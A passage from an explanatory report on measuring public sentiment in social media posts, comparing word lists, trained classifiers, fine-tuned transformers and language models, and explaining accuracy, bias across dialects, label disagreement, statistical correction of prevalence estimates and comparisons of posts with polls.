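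The program then adjusts the scores for context. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues) contains the rules used in NLTK, a popular collection of free software for processing language. A word such as "very" strengthens a scored word that follows it by up to 0.293. Putting a scored word in capitals strengthens it by 0.733 if other words in the post are in lower case. Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the whole post. If the post contains "but", the program halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. If one of the three words before a scored word is a negation such as "not", "never" or "isn't", the program multiplies the scored word's score by −0.74.

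Finally, the program converts the total, S, into a "compound" score between −1 and 1:

compound = S / √(S² + 15)

"The water isn't great" has one scored word, so S is 3.1 × −0.74 = −2.29 and the compound score is −0.51, which is clearly negative. In "Great, no water again. Thanks.", "great" scores 3.1, "no" scores −1.2 and "thanks" scores 1.9. The total is 3.8, and the compound score is

3.8 / √(14.44 + 15) = 0.70

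VADER therefore labels an angry customer as strongly positive. None of its rules connects the praise to the missing water.

A post's label also depends on the cut-offs applied to its score. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores of 0.05 and above as positive and −0.05 and below as negative, but the *About the Scoring* page of VADER's documentation gives 0.5 and −0.5. "The service was great but the water was horrible" scores −0.49, which is negative by the first rule and neutral by the second. Two reports based on VADER may therefore differ only because they use different cut-offs.

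Word lists are still useful because they are free, need no labelled posts and always give the same answer, which anyone can check by hand. They are also very fast. In 2014 VADER could process a collection of texts on a laptop in a fraction of a second, while some trained classifiers took tens of minutes. But keeping the list up to date takes work. VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* recommends having ten people rate every new word, and the release history in *VADER Sentiment Analysis* (Hutto, 2014) ends in May 2020.

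### A classifier trained on labelled posts

An operator can ask people to label whole posts instead of scoring words, then use a program to work out which words matter. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest such programs, counts how often each word appears in posts of each category. Suppose the water company's staff have labelled 500 negative and 500 positive posts, with neutral posts left out to keep the calculation short.

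| Word | Negative posts containing it | Positive posts containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| no | 150 | 30 | 5 |
| water | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| again | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| thanks | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |

The program multiplies the ratios: 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 5 × 0.25 = 3.1. The post is about three times as likely to be negative as positive, so the probability that it is negative is 76 percent. The program labels the post correctly, but only because customers who complain often write "no" and "again". It would also label "Great, no leaks again. Thanks." as negative, unless "leaks" were much more common in praise than in complaints. The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent of the others.

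Training a classifier on the company's own subject makes it fit that subject but less suited to others. Hutto and Gilbert trained several kinds of classifier on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion articles. In three of these four areas, VADER did as well as or better than the classifiers trained for that area. They also point out that short posts contain few words, so a training set will lack many of the words that appear in later posts.

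### A fine-tuned transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to the other words in the text. "Great" therefore gets different numbers in "great pressure today" and in "great, no water". Developers first train the network on a huge amount of ordinary text, for example by hiding words and having it predict them. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of posts labelled by sentiment. Many of the transformers that researchers use to classify sentiment are based on Google's BERT, released in 2018.

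For each post, the fine-tuned network produces a raw score for every category. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If our post scored 2 for negative, 1 for positive and 0 for neutral, the probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the program would label the post negative.

The accuracy of a fine-tuned network depends on the labelled posts used to train it. A network fine-tuned on customers' complaints about outages will have been trained on many examples of sarcastic thanks. One fine-tuned on product reviews, where "great" and "thanks" are nearly always sincere, may well label a sarcastic "thanks" positive. Labelling is the main expense. If a person takes ten seconds per post, labelling 5,000 posts takes 14 hours, or about 42 hours if three people label each one. After that, a company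 can run the network cheaply on its own computer, without sending the posts elsewhere.

### A language model with instructions

The water company might instruct a language model: "Label this post positive, neutral or negative according to how its author feels about the water service. Treat sarcastic praise as negative. Reply with the label only." A current model will very probably label our post negative. It would probably do so even without the sentence about sarcasm, because its training text includes many posts that thank a company for failing.

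Writing good instructions for a language model takes some work. For *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025), five experts each labelled 400 practice posts from online health forums, met to discuss their disagreements, and wrote a codebook with definitions, examples, and rules for mixed or implied feelings. The researchers then put the codebook's rules in the models' instructions. Adding a few labelled examples raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-4.1, from 83 to 86 percent.

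Language models asked to choose a sentiment label from a list sometimes give one that isn't on it. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis*, Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues (2025) allowed only positive, neutral and negative, but one model answered "mixed" for one post. Invalid labels became more common when they put more than 20 posts in a request. A tool should therefore check every answer against the list before counting it.

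The same model can also give different answers to the same post, because it chooses its words partly at random. Tohidi and colleagues set this randomness to zero. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025), a study of vaccine and tobacco posts, instead collected 20 answers to each post and measured how often the majority of three answers drawn at random was right.

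An operator might ask the model how confident it is in each answer and send the doubtful posts to a person. Li and colleagues tested this by asking models for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only OpenAI's o3, with examples in its instructions, gave scores that rose and fell with its accuracy. The smaller o3-mini scored nearly all its answers above 0.8, right or wrong, and GPT-4.1's scores were no more useful, so with those models few posts would have been sent to a person.

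Tohidi and colleagues paid less than one cent to classify 900 posts with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 32 cents with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and waited between two and four minutes. At those rates, classifying 10,000 posts would cost at most $3.60, while X charges $50 to supply them.

| | Word list | Trained classifier | Fine-tuned transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, no water again. Thanks." | Positive | Negative, with the counts above | Depends on the training posts | Very probably negative |
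| Labelled posts needed | None, except for testing | Hundreds or thousands | Usually thousands | None, except for testing |
| Main cost | Updating the list | Labelling | Labelling and a suitable computer | A fee for each post |
| Speed | Thousands of posts a second | Similar once trained | Hundreds a second on a graphics processor | A few a second, or more with parallel requests |
| Same answer each time | Yes | Yes, until retrained | Yes, until retrained | Not always, and the vendor may change the model |

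### How often the labels are right

The health forum study by Li and colleagues compared three of these methods on 200 posts from each of two British forums, one for people with asthma and one for people with lung disease. The five experts labelled every post, and the majority label counted as correct. Language models got 81 to 89 percent right, compared with 48 to 72 percent for word lists and fine-tuned versions of BioBERT, a transformer trained on medical text.

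That gap exaggerates the advantage of language models. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned BioBERT on tweets, not forum posts, and one version used 143,903 tweets about Covid-19 that a program had labelled. The study's precision and recall figures also imply that about 137 of the 200 posts from the second forum were positive, so a program that labelled every post positive would have scored 68 percent. The best of the older methods scored barely higher.

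Fine-tuned models can still do better than language models given instructions when researchers have plenty of labelled text of the right kind. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) compared the two methods on Turkish texts with three categories, and fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish transformer, did better overall. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an evaluation by Zhang and colleagues on 26 datasets, in which language models did well at simple sentiment labelling but fell behind fine-tuned models on harder tasks. Tohidi and colleagues give figures from the same evaluation: ChatGPT reached 97 percent of a fine-tuned model's accuracy on simple tasks, but when choosing among five levels of sentiment it got 52 percent right and the fine-tuned model 66 percent. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since that evaluation.

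Accuracy also varies with the subject, the platform and the opinion expressed. Kim and colleagues collected Facebook and Twitter posts about the HPV vaccine and heated tobacco products. Three experts had labelled each post. On 1,600 posts that clearly took a side, the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 ranged from about 0.69 to 0.98. The models were generally better on vaccines than on heated tobacco, possibly because people have written far more about vaccines.

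The researchers then added 400 posts that the experts had labelled neutral, and the models' accuracy on these was only 31 to 79 percent. Llama 3, the best model on posts that took a side, was the worst on neutral posts about vaccines, classifying 31 percent correctly on Facebook and 39 percent on Twitter. A company that tested models only on clear praise and clear complaints would have chosen the one most likely to mistake a neutral post about vaccines for an opinion.

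The Persian study found much smaller differences between models. On 300 positive, 300 neutral and 300 negative texts, the four models scored between 79.6 and 80.7 percent, with no statistically significant difference. They made different kinds of mistakes, however. GPT-4o labelled 58 of the negative texts neutral, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 50 of the neutral texts positive. For a water company looking for complaints, labelling negative texts neutral is the more serious error.

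Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025), in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, tested five models from 2023 on nearly 17,000 South African tweets about public services, written in English, Sepedi and Setswana. GPT-4 did best, mislabeling 8.2 percent of tweets, and GPT-3.5 did worst, mislabeling 12.5 percent. Taking a majority vote of all five models cut the error rate to 0.5 percent.

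This last figure is hard to believe. Five models that are each wrong about one time in ten could reach it only if their mistakes were almost independent, but a sarcastic post that misleads one model is likely to mislead the others. The labellers all disagreed on 0.6 percent of a sample of 1,000 tweets. The study's F1 scores are also inconsistent with its error rates. Voting probably helps, but it is unlikely to remove nearly every error.

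Most results for newer models come from other kinds of text. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 93.6 percent accurate on a standard collection of sentences from financial news. Qwen 2.5, a free model that a company can run itself, was not significantly worse. Edited news is easier to classify than angry posts typed on a phone. The sentiment scores also had no significant link with the next day's share returns, so accurate labels did not make them useful for every purpose.

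An operator who writes careful instructions for a model that sorts real posts into three sentiment categories can expect it to mislabel roughly one post in ten to one in five. Models on sale in late 2026 are better than most of those tested and may well make fewer errors, but part of the remaining error comes from the posts themselves and the people who label them.

### Posts that mislead a classifier

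Sarcasm is hardest to recognise when the post contains no clue. "Great, no water again" mentions the failure, so a good model can detect that the praise doesn't fit. "Lovely service from the water company today" is usually sincere, but the same words would be sarcastic during an outage. In 2020 Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy published a collection of tweets that the people who wrote them had labelled as sarcastic or not. Detectors that had done well on earlier collections did badly on this one, and other people often misjudged the tweets too.

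Negation is mainly a problem for tools that use word lists. VADER checks for negation only in the three words before a sentiment word, so "Not one of my neighbours thinks the water is good" scores 0.44, which is positive by Hutto and Gilbert's cut-off. "The water wasn't horrible today" also scores as positive, at 0.43, although the writer hardly sounds pleased. Transformers and language models process the whole sentence and seldom make such mistakes in a short post.

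Some posts express two feelings, which a single positive or negative label can't capture. "The engineer was lovely, but this is our third burst pipe since May" praises an employee and complains about the network. Li and colleagues found many such posts on health forums, where one post might combine gratitude to other patients with fear of a treatment and frustration with the health service. "Mixed" may be the most accurate label for these posts. An operator can add it as a category, as Kim and colleagues did, or ask the model separate questions about the staff and the supply. The second option is more useful to a manager who has to decide what to fix.

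Posts often lack context because people reply to each other. "Same here, every single morning" is a complaint under a post about brown water and a compliment under a post about good coffee. If the tool sends the classifier only the reply, the classifier can only guess. In Kim and colleagues' study, most errors were posts that took a side but were labeled neutral. These errors were more common on Twitter than on Facebook, where longer posts give more clues. The simplest remedy is to send the classifier the original post along with the reply.

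A picture can reverse the meaning of a post's text. "Loving the new colour" above a photo of a bath full of brown water is a complaint. Many language models now accept images and would probably recognise the sarcasm if the monitoring tool sent them the photo. Customers should ask the vendor whether its tool sends images, because a tool that sends only the text will classify this post as positive.

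Slang changes faster than word lists can be updated. VADER gives "sick" a single, negative score, so it lowers the rating of a post praising a new shower as "sick". Its programmers added exceptions for a few phrases, such as "the bomb", which scores +3, but an operator would have to add each newer phrase by hand. Language models can interpret most widespread slang but are weaker on words that became popular after their training or that only one town uses.

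### Sentiment and stance

Even a correct sentiment label may not show the author's stance, which is their position for or against a named target. Suppose a city is deciding whether to add fluoride to its water. A resident who writes "Furious that the council STILL hasn't approved fluoride" expresses negative sentiment but supports fluoride. Another who writes "So happy they dropped the fluoride plan!" expresses positive sentiment but opposes it.

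The difference between a post's sentiment and its writer's position can change a decision. For example, 100 people might each post once about a council's plan. Sixty support it, but 40 of these are angry about the delay. Forty oppose it, and 30 of these are angry that the council is considering it at all. A sentiment chart would show 70 percent of the posts as negative, and a councillor could easily read that as 70 percent opposition, when 60 percent of the people support the plan. The commercial tools that Grizāne and colleagues reviewed had the same problem with posts about war.

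Researchers' terminology adds to the confusion. Kim and colleagues call their categories sentiments, but their instructions were to judge whether a post was for or against the vaccine or the tobacco product, so they measured stance. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would recognise anger or pleasure. Anyone comparing two tools should check what each one measures.

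Language models make stance easier to measure, since the operator only has to name the target: "Is the author for or against adding fluoride to the city's water, or is the position unclear?" Tohidi and colleagues report that He and colleagues got better results on posts about vaccination, masks and health care reform when the instructions included the context and the target. The "unclear" option is important because without it the model has to assign a side to a resident who only asks when the council will vote.

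### Languages, dialects and groups

A sentiment tool can be accurate on average and still misread one group of customers. Many dialects of English, including African American English, use two negatives to make a statement stronger, but VADER, a tool based on a word list, treats each negative as a reversal. It gives "Water has never been good" a score of −0.34, which is negative. In "Water ain't never been good", which makes the same complaint, it reverses the score of "good" twice and gives 0.26, which is positive.

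Tools that rely on word lists can also misclassify posts in Scots. "Water's pure mingin the day" means that the water is really disgusting today. A tool whose list lacks "mingin" would miss the complaint, and could even count "pure" as praise.

Sentiment classifiers can learn from their training data to treat groups of people differently. In 2018 Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested 219 entries to SemEval, a yearly competition whose tweet collections used to be the standard test for sentiment classifiers. They used sentences that were identical except for a name or a word such as "he" or "she". More than three quarters of the systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender or race, although the differences were mostly small.

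Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found larger gaps in a related task, detecting offensive language. Classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The labelling of the training data was part of the cause. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

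Language models also show bias against dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several models, including GPT-4, texts with the same meaning in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the speakers were like. The models linked the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "ignorant", even though they mostly described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. The study tested attitudes to speakers rather than sentiment labels, but it gives operators reason to check whether their model reads a plain complaint in dialect as angrier than it is.

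The evidence on whole languages is more encouraging. In the South African study, GPT-4 mislabelled 8.6 percent of English tweets, 7.0 percent of Sepedi tweets and 7.3 percent of Setswana tweets. The lower error rates in Sepedi and Setswana are surprising, since far less training text exists in those languages. English instructions worked slightly better than instructions in the language of the tweets. But accuracy may also differ between communities that share a language. Tohidi and colleagues note that some Persian words are positive in one Persian-speaking community and negative in another, so an accuracy of 80 percent for "Persian" may not apply to Iranians and Afghans alike.

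A water company can check whether its tool works equally well across languages and dialects by calculating recall, the share of complaints the tool finds, for the labelled posts in each. Suppose the tool finds 85 of 100 complaints in standard English and 60 of 100 in the dialect of a poorer district. The overall recall of 73 percent doesn't show this gap, and managers would think people in the poorer district were more satisfied.

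### When people disagree about the label

Every accuracy figure measures how well a program matches labels that people chose, and people often disagree about the labels. The five experts in the health forum study all had doctorates and had trained with the same codebook. The same pair agreed most often in both samples, on 82 percent of the asthma posts and 86 percent of the lung disease posts.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who label at random will sometimes match. Researchers correct for this with a measure called kappa:

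kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the asthma posts, chance would have produced about 38 percent agreement between the pair, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.38) / 0.62 = 0.71. The pair agreed more often on the lung disease posts, at 86 percent, but most of those posts were positive, which raises chance agreement to about 58 percent and lowers kappa to (0.86 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.67. For all five experts together, kappa was 0.59 for the asthma posts and 0.52 for the lung disease posts, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

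Li and colleagues found no significant difference between how well the language models agreed with the experts and how well the experts agreed with each other. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) has a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5. Three people labelled 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as positive or negative about the market. GPT-5's agreement with the majority label was 0.80, while the three people's agreement with each other was 0.67 to 0.71.

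This doesn't show that GPT-5 reads tweets better than people do, because agreeing with a majority of three is easier than agreeing with one colleague, whose mistakes aren't outvoted. The same effect helps to explain VADER's most favorable result. Hutto and Gilbert compared it with the average opinion of 20 people on about 4,200 tweets, and it achieved an F1 of 0.96, while individual people achieved 0.84. They had also recruited and trained those 20 people in the same way as the people who scored the word list, and had written 200 of the tweets themselves to test the program's rules. On the asthma forum, VADER was the best of the word lists but was right only about 60 percent of the time.

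Labels can also be wrong. Before using their Persian texts, Tohidi and colleagues had a native speaker check 150 of the existing labels, and the speaker accepted 136, or 91 percent. If about 9 percent of all the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 91 percent against them. A model that scores 80 percent could be right anywhere from 71 to 89 percent of the time, depending on how often its answers match the wrong labels. A one-point difference between two models on such data is no reason to buy one over the other.

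Vendors can raise a tool's reported accuracy by leaving out posts whose sentiment people disagree about. Suppose three people label 100 posts, all agree on 70, and split two to one on the other 30. A tool matches the majority label on 67 of the 70 agreed posts and 18 of the 30 disputed ones, so it is right on 85 percent of all the posts. A vendor who drops the disputed posts, on the grounds that they have no reliable label, can advertise 96 percent. A buyer will need to classify both kinds, so before comparing vendors' figures, the buyer should ask how many people labelled each post, how often they agreed, and what happened to the posts they disagreed on.

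## Estimating public opinion from classified posts

Managers usually want to know what share of the posts about their company are negative and whether that share is rising. Counting the classifier's labels can give a badly wrong answer even when the classifier is accurate.

### Why accurate labels can add up to a wrong percentage

Suppose the water company collects 6,000 relevant posts in a calm month, and 600 of them, or 10 percent, are negative. A tool with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent flags 480 of the 600 negative posts and 540 of the other 5,400. The monthly report therefore shows 1,020 negative posts, or 17 percent, instead of the true 10 percent. The tool has still labelled 5,340 of the 6,000 posts correctly, so its vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 89 percent.

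In *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), one of the first studies to compare tweets with opinion polls, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues argued that a classifier's mistakes on single posts matter little because they cancel out over many posts. They cancel out only if the tool wrongly adds about as many posts as it misses, and here it adds 540 and misses 120. Collecting more posts doesn't help, since the estimate would still be 17 percent with 60,000 posts.

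The tool also understates change. If the true share doubles to 20 percent, it flags 960 posts correctly and 480 wrongly, and reports 24 percent, a rise of only about two fifths. With these error rates, the tool overestimates the share when fewer than a third of the posts are negative and underestimates it when more than a third are. At a true share of 50 percent, it would report 45 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same crossover for labels from language models.

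### Correcting the percentage

If the company knows the tool's error rates, it can work backwards. The reported share consists of the negative posts the tool catches plus the other posts it flags by mistake:

reported share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

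For the calm month, that is (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10 percent. For the month in which complaints doubled, it is (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 20 percent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rederives it for researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers. The two estimates of bot posts about Cracker Barrel also use this formula.

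*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable with a weak classifier, one whose recall and false positive rate are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. With a recall of 55 percent and a false positive rate of 35 percent, a one-point error in the reported share becomes a five-point error in the corrected share. The formula can even give a share below zero, which means that at least one of the error rates is wrong. For example, with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, a reported negative share of 9 percent would give (9 − 10) / 70.

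The company has to estimate those error rates from posts that people have labelled. Suppose staff label 400 of the 6,000 posts, chosen at random, which takes just over an hour at ten seconds a post. Only about 40 of the 400 will be negative, so the recall estimate depends on those 40. Errors in the false positive rate affect the result more here. If the true false positive rate is 10 percent but the sample gives 13 percent, the formula turns the reported 17 percent negative into 6 percent, when about 10 percent of posts are actually negative.

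The company could also ignore the tool and report the share of negative posts among the 400, which would be more precise than the formula. Newer methods, called prediction-powered inference, do better by using the tool's labels to adjust the estimate from human labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for them. Suppose staff find that 11 percent of their 400 posts are negative. The tool flagged 19 percent of those same posts but only 17 percent of the rest, so the 400 probably contain slightly too many negative posts. The simplest version subtracts the two-point difference and gives 9 percent. A refined version, PPI++, subtracts only part of it, depending on how closely the tool's labels follow people's. With this tool the best fraction is about 0.4, which gives 10.2 percent.

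| How the company uses the 400 labels | Range of most estimates when the true share is 10% |
|---|---|
| To measure the error rates for the correction formula | 5.4 to 14.6% |
| Alone, ignoring the tool | 7.1 to 12.9% |
| With the machine labels, subtracting the whole difference | 6.7 to 13.3% |
| With the machine labels, subtracting the best fraction of it | 7.5 to 12.5% |

The estimate in the last row is about as precise as one the company would get by labelling 565 posts by hand without the tool, so the 5,600 machine labels saved it from reading only 165 more posts. If the classifier had a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, the same 400 hand labels would give the precision of about 1,450. Staff should decide how many posts to label before they start, because the usual margins of error don't hold if they keep labelling until they get a result they want.

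The old formula's one advantage is that its two error rates describe the classifier, so the company can reuse them next month without labelling more posts. The newer methods need fresh labels from every collection they measure. The company can't reuse the size of the correction, though, because the tool's figure was 7 points too high in the calm month but only 4 points too high when complaints doubled. Subtracting 7 again would give 17 percent instead of 20.

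Reusing the error rates is safe only while they stay the same. Suppose the company launches a cartoon mascot called Muddy, and the tool mistakes many cheerful posts about it for complaints, raising the false positive rate from 10 to 15 percent. The true share of negative posts is still 10 percent, but the tool now reports 21.5 percent, which the old correction turns into 16.4 percent. Managers would see a false rise of about six points. The same kind of error can occur when a vendor replaces the language model inside its tool without telling anyone.

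The error rates also have to come from the same kind of posts as the posts being counted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. They measured its errors on 164 pairs and applied the formula to 65,704. None of the 164 pairs had two comments written by people, so the researchers had to assume that the model was equally reliable on such pairs, which they called plausible but untested. An operator who measures errors on X and applies them to Reddit likewise assumes that the classifier is equally reliable on both. If a chart counts each post by how many people saw it, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends drawing and weighting the labelled sample in the same way, since widely seen posts may be harder to classify.

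Another approach estimates the share of posts in each category without classifying every post. Daniel Hopkins and Gary King published it in 2010, and King's company, Crimson Hexagon, built its product on it. People label a set of posts, and a program records how often combinations of words appear in each category. It then looks for the mix of categories that best explains how often those combinations appear in the whole collection. The share of complaints can differ between the labelled set and the collection, but complaints must use much the same words in both, so new slang can make this method less accurate as well.

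### Comparing groups with machine labels

Most reports then compare percentages, for example between two districts or before and after an apology. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such comparisons go wrong when a language model labels the texts. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, many of them based on tweets, and had 18 models label the texts using several wordings of the instructions. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets containing "Trump" were more likely than others to describe content moderation as a problem. They repeated each test with human labels, and counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if it differed.

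The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 percent of cases and the smallest in about 50 percent, while random labels would have done so in 53 percent. GPT-4o, one of the best, missed 32 percent of the differences that people's labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4 percent. Where people's labels showed no difference, it found one 26 percent of the time. When it found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40 percent on average.

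High accuracy did not prevent this, since on one task half the conclusions were wrong even though the models' F1 score reached 0.93. The water company could get a false result in the same way by comparing two districts, each with 3,000 posts, of which 10 percent are truly negative. If the tool's false positive rate is 10 percent in one district and 15 percent in the other, perhaps because people there joke more, it will label 17 percent of posts negative in the first and 21.5 percent in the second. With so many posts, that gap would be highly significant in a standard statistical test, and more posts would make the false result look more certain.

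Part of the 31 percent comes from how the study defines an error. When people's labels put a result close to a statistical test's cut-off, changing a few labels can move it to the other side. Baumann and colleagues found error rates of nearly 70 percent near the cut-off, where a second team of people would also have reversed some of the conclusions. But errors remained common far from the cut-off, even though the researchers had already removed the texts that people disagreed about, which should have made the labelling easier.

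The word "hacking" in the paper's title refers to deliberate misuse. In 94 percent of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instruction wording produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70 percent. A consultant who wants to show that a campaign improved a client's image can try several instructions and report only the result that shows an improvement, and readers of the final chart could not tell.

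Human labels did most to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion. Using 100 human labels alone produced a false difference about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 percent when human labels were mixed with a model's uncorrected ones. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20 percent. Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference reduced false differences to roughly the 5 percent that such tests are meant to allow, but they missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than the uncorrected mixture. Choosing the model that did best on a labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, cut the overall risk by about 4 percentage points. The style of the instructions made hardly any difference on average.

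The study's design somewhat favours human labels, because it treats them as correct by definition and because 1,000 labels could cover up to 70 percent of a dataset. For a company with millions of posts, 1,000 labels would miss many small differences. The newest models tested were of GPT-4o's generation, and the far more capable models on sale in late 2026 should do better. Larger models did better in the study, though the gains shrank as the models grew. Baumann and colleagues advise choosing the model and the wording before looking at any results, and reporting every combination tried.

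### Asking a language model for the total

Some operators paste a few hundred posts into a chatbot and ask what percentage are negative, without first classifying each post. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested how well this works, using 470 questions about sets of 10 to 1,000 tweets that people had already labelled for sentiment, emotion, hate speech, stance and similar categories. Some questions asked whether a set contained any posts of a certain kind. Others asked for a count or a percentage, or whether one category was larger than another.

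The commercial models, small and cheap versions of Gemini, GPT and Grok, did well at detecting whether a kind of post was present, with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.89, but scored 0.55 to 0.68 on comparisons. On counting questions, their typical error was about a quarter of the size of the set, so on 400 posts they might be out by 100. On one set of hate speech questions, GPT-5.4 Mini's numerical answers were less accurate than giving the same fixed number every time. Errors on counts and percentages grew for every group of models once a set had more than about 500 posts, and most of the freely available models also got worse at yes-or-no questions.

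Shi and colleagues had the models answer without writing out reasoning or running code, and they expect stronger systems to do better. A current model that can write programs will normally label the posts one by one and use a program to count the labels, which removes counting errors but not labelling errors. Many monitoring tools now include a chat window for questions about the data. Before quoting a percentage from it, an operator should find out whether a program counted stored labels or the model estimated the figure from reading the posts.

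### How posts compare with polls

A corrected figure gives the share of posts that are negative, but it may not reflect public opinion. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing tweets with surveys. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if two series rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

O'Connor and colleagues analyzed a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. For a chosen word, such as "jobs", they took the tweets containing it and divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative one. Their crude word list counted "will" as positive even in "I will go", but the score for "jobs", averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's index of Americans' economic confidence. The score for "Obama" had nearly the same correlation with his approval rating in 2009. A telephone poll of a thousand people cost tens of thousands of dollars,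 and the researchers suggested tweets might supplement or even replace such polls.

Other results in the same study were weaker. The score for "Obama" had no meaningful correlation (−0.08) with the 2008 election polls. The scores for "job" and "economy" had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.07 with the Gallup index that "jobs" had followed closely. The tweets also added very little to what the polls already showed. Forecasts of Gallup's index had a correlation of 0.78 with the real figure when based on tweets from a month earlier, 0.80 when based on the index's own value a month earlier, and 0.81 when based on both.

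In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (2019), Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues again compared the "jobs" tweets with the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index. O'Connor and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.64, and the 2019 team first found 0.65. The correlation fell to 0.00 when they used an equally reasonable daily score, subtracting negative tweets from positive ones and dividing by the total. With the original method, the correlation was 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011 and 0.02 in 2012.

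Conrad and colleagues also sorted the tweets by subject. Only about 8 percent concerned news or politics, and others were job advertisements or remarks about Steve Jobs. The advertisements had the highest correlation with consumer sentiment, 0.71, compared with 0.17 for tweets about the economy and politics. They concluded that the original relationship was probably a coincidence. Such coincidences are common, because any two series that both drift downwards for a year will correlate strongly. The early result also depended on matching tweets with survey answers given 50 days later, and nobody has explained why Twitter users would be seven weeks ahead of everyone else.

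Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016), in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter*, had reached nearly the opposite result. They scored the words that appeared alongside "job" in tweets and found that the link with the Michigan index became much stronger from 2011, about when the link for "jobs" was breaking down. They also found that the mood of tweets about Obama matched his approval rating a quarter later. Both series mostly declined over the period, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The team published daily data for more than 10,000 words, and anyone who compares enough of them with a poll will find some that fit by chance.

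Comparisons between places avoid the problem of shared trends. *After Sandy Hook Elementary* (Benton, Hancock and colleagues, 2016) used hashtags to sort American tweets about guns into those for and against gun control. It compared each state's balance with 20 polls on background checks for gun buyers and found a correlation of 0.51. With so few polls, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The hashtags also covered only 0.6 percent of the 70 million tweets collected, and the study counted tweets, not people. At best, the method put the states in roughly the right order, without measuring how many people in any state supported background checks.

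Attempts to estimate election support from tweets have had mixed results. In 2010 Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues reported that each German party's share of mentions on Twitter came close to its share of the vote in 2009. Andreas Jungherr, Pascal Jürgens and Harald Schoen replied that the result depended on which parties were included. If the small Pirate Party, popular with internet users, had been counted, it would have come first with about 35 percent of mentions, although it received only 2 percent of votes. The 2016 study of Trump and Clinton tweets by Bovet and colleagues did better, after assigning each user to a side instead of counting tweets and training its classifier on data from that campaign. Its estimates closely followed the New York Times average of national polls, though the researchers could check their method only because those polls existed.

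All these comparisons used tweets from before 2023, when academics lost free access to the data. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) instead compares polls for the 2024 American presidential election with language models' own predictions of the candidates' popularity. The models learned from news articles and opinion pieces as well as posts, so even a close match would not show that the posts a monitoring tool collects can replace a poll.

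### The same people in posts and in surveys

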